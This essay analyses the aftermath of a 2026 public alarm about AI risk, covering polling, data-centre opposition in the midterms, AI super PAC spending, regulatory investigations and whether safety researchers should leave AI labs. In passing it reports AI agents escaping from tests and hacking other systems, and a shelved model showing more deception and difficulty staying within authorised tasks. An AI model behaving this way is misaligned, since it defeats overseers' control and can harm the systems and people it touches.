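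Quinnipiac asked in March, and again six months later, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed. This repeated question is the best available evidence on whether the alarm changed opinion, and it suggests that the alarm had little effect. However, the question was about daily life, and people might become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of chatbots at work. Two polls six months apart would also miss a rise in worry between March and August that was followed by a fall.

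The trend is clearer on data centres. Tracking polls by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup each found opinion moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition in early spring. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Coxon's post came later, so it could not have caused this opposition.

The polls agree fairly well on the pace of AI development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing than for stopping. Quinnipiac also asked about a trade-off, which earlier pollsters had mostly avoided. 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9% would not. This is still a weak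 test of whether people accept trade-offs, because "slows down AI development" may sound like a benefit to many of them.

The two polls appear to disagree about rogue AI because they used different question formats. CBS let respondents express several worries, and most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac made respondents choose between two concerns, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents, while 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm. Anyone who fears both but fears human misuse slightly more would count in the CBS majority but not in Quinnipiac's 33%.

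### How 56% and 1% can both be right

The same problem produced a confusing argument about the midterm elections on 3 November.

| Source | What voters had to do | AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October poll | Name the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News, exit poll | Say how large a factor it was in their vote | 56% "crucial" or "major" |
| Cygnal, after the election | Say what drove their vote | 1% |

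Suppose 100 people have voted, and 56 of them call data centres a major factor. Most of those 56 will also call prices, President Trump or corruption a major factor. If all 100 are then asked to name the single thing that drove their vote, and 55 of the 56 care even slightly more about something else, only one person will name data centres. The two results are compatible because the first question measures how many people care about data centres, and the second measures how many care about them more than about everything else.

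The subjects also overlap. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that voters' main worry about data centres was the price of electricity, and that the cost of living topped NBC's October list. A voter who blames a nearby data centre for his high electricity bill may well answer "prices". Questions that allow only one answer therefore understate the issue's importance. But the exit poll probably overstates it, because people who are asked about one subject at a time can call every one of them major without having to choose between them.

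Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, gave the 1% figure at an event described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). But when Cygnal asked in the same poll which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Neither format measures how many votes a position would gain or lose, which is the kind of salience that matters to a politician. Advertising results come a little closer. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, and before the election operatives in both parties had said the message was performing poorly. Reason's explanation is that nearly every candidate had turned against data centres by then, so opposing them no longer set anyone apart. Candidates in difficult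 seats may also have been more willing to try a new message. Either explanation could be right, but the advertising results don't support the idea that data centres won the election.

### Money, seats and a Democratic wave

Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. All three states have many data centres, and the winning candidates had taken a hard line on them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres contributed to these victories.

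It may have helped, but the election offers very little proof. Trump was unpopular on almost every subject, and voters who wanted to punish him had to vote against the party that was friendlier to data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it published were "AI boosters" on its scorecard, or 87%. That sounds damning until one asks how many Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. If the share among all House Republicans were 85%, then 15 members picked from a hat would be expected to include about 13 boosters. (Newsweek's Senate figure is worse, because it describes two of five defeated senators as 60%.)

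The AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats and did badly. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation, spent $4.8 million on Republican Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Most of the Republicans it supported in close races also lost. Since Republicans lost with support from either network, the dispute over AI regulation probably did not decide these races, and the results are weak evidence of voters' views on AI.

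The best test of the money's influence came in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where party affiliation could not affect the result. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a candidate it wanted to make an example of, despite spending much less than Public First, but it had not elected an opponent of regulation. By October Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

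Local ballots provide much stronger evidence, because people voted directly on data centres. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centres and other developments. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes, so the national wave cannot explain them.

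The 41 places were not typical of the country, since measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found big majorities against local data centres in its exit polls.

### Data centres or extinction

Coxon and Hubinger were not talking about electricity. Anyone who hoped that public pressure would reduce the risk of extinction needs to know whether this anger was about that risk or something else.

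Most of the alarm was about problems other than existential risk, such as bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether the companies would use them for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard young union members in Michigan worry that AI would take the jobs they were training for. A town can protect its own water supply by banning a data centre, but the company can build in the next county and train an equally dangerous model there.

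There is some overlap, because training the most advanced models takes enormous computing power, and enough local refusals would slow companies down whether or not any voter intended it. Data Center Watch, which follows these disputes, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. For someone who wants a pause, local opposition has had a larger practical effect than any protest march. But such a slowdown doesn't provide safety tests, audits or a way to shut down a dangerous system, and developers can escape it by moving to places with fewer objectors.

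Persily also thought that wider fears about AI affected how people saw data centres, and that executives' public warnings had added to those fears. If so, a vote against a data centre may be the only vote on AI that most people have ever had. Mamo summarised voters as not angry about any one thing but feeling that the world was "less and less in their control". Safety researchers also fear a loss of control, specifically over AI systems.

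The results fit Anton Leicht's warning the year before that a broad movement would end up campaigning on easier causes than preventing extinction. But no AI safety movement had organised these voters. The easier cause arose independently, and safety campaigners now have to decide whether to join it.

On Newsweek's scorecard, Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average positions on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed by party only on data centres. The partisan split that Dan Kahan's work would predict has therefore appeared over data centres, on which local voters of both parties agree, but mostly not over safety, where researchers see the greatest danger. A safety bill might still find sponsors in both parties if its supporters can keep it separate from the dispute over data centres.

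### What caused the decisions that followed

Governments and companies made several important decisions in the months around the alarm, but the dates and stated reasons suggest causes other than the alarm.

| Decision | Date | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates Anthropic and OpenAI | Began in the summer | Earlier safety incidents |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for outside evaluators | 12 September | Incidents and alarm together |
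| California's governor speeds up an AI oversight law | 18 September | The alarm |
| OpenAI shelves a new model | Reported 28 September | The company's own tests |
| EU plans formal investigations | Reported 4 December | Incidents and new legal powers |

The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI started before Coxon resigned, so he can't have caused it. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from both companies as part of the inquiry, which concerns possible breaches of consumer protection law. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had widened the inquiry and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Public concern may have encouraged that step, but agencies often ask for testimony once they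 have read the documents.

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems, and the Commission had gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers only on 2 August. The disclosures and the new powers both came before Coxon became publicly known. The powers come from the AI Act, which the public warnings of 2023 had helped to strengthen, so those warnings may have contributed more to the Commission's plan than the alarm of September 2026.

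OpenAI's decision is harder to classify. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had also slowed work on its Astra model in August because of cybersecurity concerns, so it could be cautious without a public outcry. But people still had to decide what to do about the test results. Releasing a model that had failed the tests would have been much more embarrassing than in July, because three weeks earlier much of the world had read that OpenAI was gambling with people's lives.

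Amodei promised evaluators access four days after Coxon's post, and Altman matched the promise within hours. Amodei's promise looks like a reply to Coxon because of the timing, though Berkowitz thought it was not necessarily a direct response, and Amodei's essay dwells on the Hugging Face incident. The incident gave both men a reason to act, and the public alarm probably determined which week they acted.

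The alarm most plausibly influenced ambitious politicians. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, ordered faster work on a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. On 22 September Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. The Associated Press reported that possible presidential candidates had "rushed in recent weeks" to publish proposals. They were reacting to voters, or to what they expected voters to want in 2028, and no incident that month gave them another reason to hurry. But Newsom was speeding up work on an existing law, and Moore had only proposed regulation.

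Anthony Downs would have expected public attention to fade after a few weeks, and Trump's opposition made a new federal law unlikely in that time. The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democratic victory improves its prospects a little, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, and the president can still veto it.

### Whether to leave the laboratories

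Coxon had addressed his post mainly to colleagues, asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or take the chance to demand different conditions. People who agreed about the danger were divided on the answer.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio published an article titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. For years, the usual advice to young people worried about AI had been nearly the opposite: join a laboratory, do good safety work there, and hope to influence the people in charge. By the time the article appeared, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

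The case for leaving depends on what a safety researcher contributes. If the company would build the same model at the same speed without her, her work may do little except reassure its customers, its regulators and herself. Her departure would remove that reassurance. If many researchers left together, the company might also struggle to show regulators that it was taking precautions. A single resignation will usually have no such effect. Coxon's did, and drew 150 million views, but several earlier ones lost public attention within days, and a researcher deciding whether to resign cannot count on reaching as many people.

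The best evidence for staying at an AI company came from OpenAI in September, when people inside the company had to design the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and insist that the failure mattered. If everyone who cares about safety resigns, only people who don't will be left to run such tests or decide not to. The public alarm also depended on Hubinger, who had not resigned. His statement that Anthropic had no plan was credible because he still led the team that was supposed to produce one. But an employee who stays can speak publicly only as long as the company tolerates it, and outsiders cannot know what other employees have decided not to say.

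The argument then moved from individual employees to a whole company, Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports the charge that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop earlier commitments to pause on its own if necessary. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the center's *AISN #86*.

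In 2023, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had vouched for the danger by signing the center's one-sentence statement on extinction. The new statement instead treated a company as part of the danger. Its signatories still had mixed aims. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible and presumably dislike Anthropic for asking others to slow down.

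Anthropic's conduct is less contradictory than the statement suggests. In Katja Grace's simple model of a race, a developer who fears the technology may still prefer building it to watching a rival build it alone. Such a developer would sincerely ask everyone to slow down, as Amodei did, and keep going until they agreed. The critics' best reply is that every company can say this, so the race continues even though all of them favour stopping. Anthropic had differed from the others only in promising to pause alone, and it had withdrawn that promise.

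Investors were not put off. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day. The strategy debate in the center's *AISN #85* that month was therefore about a company with far more money and a new duty to its shareholders. Safety researchers now have to persuade those shareholders as well as their managers if they stay, or, if they leave, a public that has so far voted mainly on data centres.
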